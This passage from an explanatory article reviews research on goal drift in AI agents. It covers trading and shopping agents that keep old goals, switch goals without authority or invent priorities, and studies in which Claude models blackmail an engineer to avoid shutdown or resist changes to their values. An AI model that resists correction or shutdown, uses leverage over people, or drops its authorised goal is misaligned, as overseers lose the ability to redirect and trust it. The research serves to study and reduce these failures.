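The effect was weaker in a simulated emergency room, where models had to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. Menon and colleagues measured drift as the number of patient pairs in the wrong order, divided by the largest possible number of such pairs. After a handover under pressure, only Qwen3 kept drifting noticeably. The researchers suggest that sorting a queue may be simpler than managing a portfolio.

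This test used reports of dying patients to pressure the model to treat the sickest first, which many people would consider the better goal. A drift score measures how closely an agent follows its instructions, whether or not those instructions are good.

### Scheduled changes and silent ones

Menon and colleagues also tested goal changes that the system prompt had authorised. A model had to reduce emissions until the fund's total fell below 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide per quarter, then detect this and switch to pursuing profit. The first phase lasted 16 or 32 steps and the second lasted ten.

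| Test | Models that did well |
|---|---|
| Switch after 16 steps | All the newer models except Qwen3 and standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Switch after 32 steps | Most newer models, but not Qwen3 or either version of Claude |
| Takeover from GPT-4o mini, 16-step version | GPT-5.1 and Gemini with extended reasoning |
| Takeover from GPT-4o mini, 32-step version | GPT-5.1 |

In the takeover tests, GPT-4o mini ran the fund for the whole first phase and the next ten steps. Most newer models that took over named the correct goal and put new money into profitable stocks, but kept the green stocks that the fund already owned. In a run without a takeover, Qwen3 called two of the green stocks "prime candidates for sale" but kept them because it had no explicit order to sell, even though its system prompt contained an instruction to use the entire budget, including existing investments.

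The drift score does not distinguish this behaviour from partly keeping the old goal. Suppose a model invests the same amount each quarter at constant prices, and makes every new purchase correctly but never sells anything. Ten steps after the switch, its score is 16/26, or 0.62, if the first phase lasted 16 steps, and 32/42, or 0.76, if it lasted 32. A longer first phase therefore raises the score even if the model understands its goal equally well.

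In a goal-reversal test, Menon and colleagues had a model pursue profit for 15 steps, then edited the system prompt without announcement to call for lower emissions. GPT and Gemini models switched reliably, while Qwen3 and standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. Claude with extended reasoning usually switched. The record contained no sign that the goal had ever been different, and in one run this version of Claude wrote that it had been doing "the complete opposite of my mandate", although its earlier purchases had been correct when it made them.

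When agents depend on each other, partial adoption of a new goal can be worse than none. In the earlier warehouse example, the owner lowers the weight on speed to 0.2. The robots' joint routine is then worth 7.8 if both switch, 3.6 if neither does, and 1 if only one does. If each adopts the new goal independently with probability p, the expected value is

7.8p² + 3.6(1 − p)² + 2p(1 − p).

This exceeds 3.6 only if p is above about 0.55. At p = 0.5, it is 3.35, so the owner would do better to keep the old goal. At p = 0.9, it is about 6.5. A robot that continues the pattern in its partner's record would make matters worse if the partner had not yet switched.

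### Steadiness and redirection

These experiments show several failures that call for different responses.

| Failure | Example from the trading tests | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Not noticing an authorised change | Standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 keeps pursuing profit after the prompt changes | Announce the change and record when it takes effect |
| Noticing the change but not completing it | Qwen3 names the new goal and keeps the old stocks | State what should happen to earlier decisions |
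| Changing without authority | GPT-4o mini turns to green stocks after critical messages | Make clear who may change the goal |

The last remedy depends on whether models take into account who gave an instruction. Menon and colleagues gave models a system prompt to pursue profit, then a user message to lower emissions. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run, while Gemini and standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually followed the user. Whether following the user was goal drift or a proper goal revision depends on whether the user had the right to change the goal. Menon and colleagues assumed an answer to that question.

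Training a model to resist drift could make it harder to redirect. Suppose 99 of every 100 messages that urge a new goal in the training data come from people without authority. A model that ignores all 100 would behave correctly 99% of the time and might never learn to recognise a message from someone with authority. Menon and colleagues warn that agents that resist drift more strongly may be less willing to accept correction. Such agents could also pursue a harmful or deceptive goal for longer.

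Their results show that a model can have one ability without the other. Qwen3 and standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted pressure in their own runs but failed to adopt the new goal in the reversal test, while GPT-5.1 did both. A test of pressure alone would have given all three models the same good result. Developers could instead score a model on both kinds of case, keeping the wording similar and changing the authority.

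Most of the models that kept an old goal in these tests seem to have continued a pattern or overlooked the change, which is not much like the calculated resistance that Omohundro predicted. But the goals came from prompts, and a model may have less reason to protect such goals than values it acquired in training. Arike and colleagues cite 2024 work by Greenblatt and colleagues in which language models sometimes tried to prevent changes to their values, although no prompt had told them to.

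### Priorities that nobody set

An agent can also misread a goal from the start. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, September 2026) tested agents that shop in simulated online marketplaces. In one experiment, users asked for products with two qualities, such as a light laptop with a long battery life, and gave neither priority. The agent, based on GPT-5.6 Sol, ran 50 times for each order of the two qualities.

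The agent usually bought the product that, among those it had inspected, was best for the quality mentioned first. It did so in 45 of 50 runs with one quality first and in 41 of 50 with the other first. Its explanations often included the claim that the user wanted to prioritise that quality.

The agent filled a gap in the request with a weighting that the user had not chosen. Li, Epperson and colleagues call this "objective drift", although the assigned goal did not change and the agent did not gradually depart from it. The experiment did not test updated requests, but if agents read them in the same way, a new concern that an owner added to the end of an old list might have little effect.

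The researchers also built a procedure that made the agent identify the user's objective before browsing and check its decision before buying. In marketplaces designed to steer buyers towards certain products, the procedure raised the same model's rate of optimal purchases on the hardest tasks from 0% to 80%. It also addressed other weaknesses, such as stopping the search too early, so not all of the gain can be credited to a clearer objective.

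### Trained values in new circumstances

Developers cannot write instructions for every situation, so they also rely on values that a model learns in training. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied how well these values carry over to new situations. Their tests put Claude models in fictional dilemmas, such as one where the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down.

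The most direct remedy was to train Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well. This reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the training responses also explained the assistant's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples lowered it to about 1%.

A very different kind of training used examples in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice. Three million tokens of these examples achieved the same improvement as about 85 million tokens of dilemmas like those in the test. The advice-trained model also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the test can thus stop the test from detecting misbehaviour that persists elsewhere.

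The quality of the explanations mattered a lot. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude rewrite each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. In another experiment, they trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems that behave well. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail.

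These experiments changed the circumstances but kept the intended values the same. They suggest that a model is more likely to behave well in a new situation if it has learned the reasons for its behaviour, but they do not show whether it would give up those values if its developers revised them.

Models can also behave similarly in training yet have different values. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the values the models were meant to have, before the usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could then adopt different values in new situations, depending on which documents they had been trained on earlier.

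For example, two delivery programs might both learn to avoid the road past a school, one because of exhaust fumes and the other because of the danger to children crossing. They would behave identically while the firm used diesel vans. If it switched to electric ones, the first program would start using the road and the second would still avoid it.
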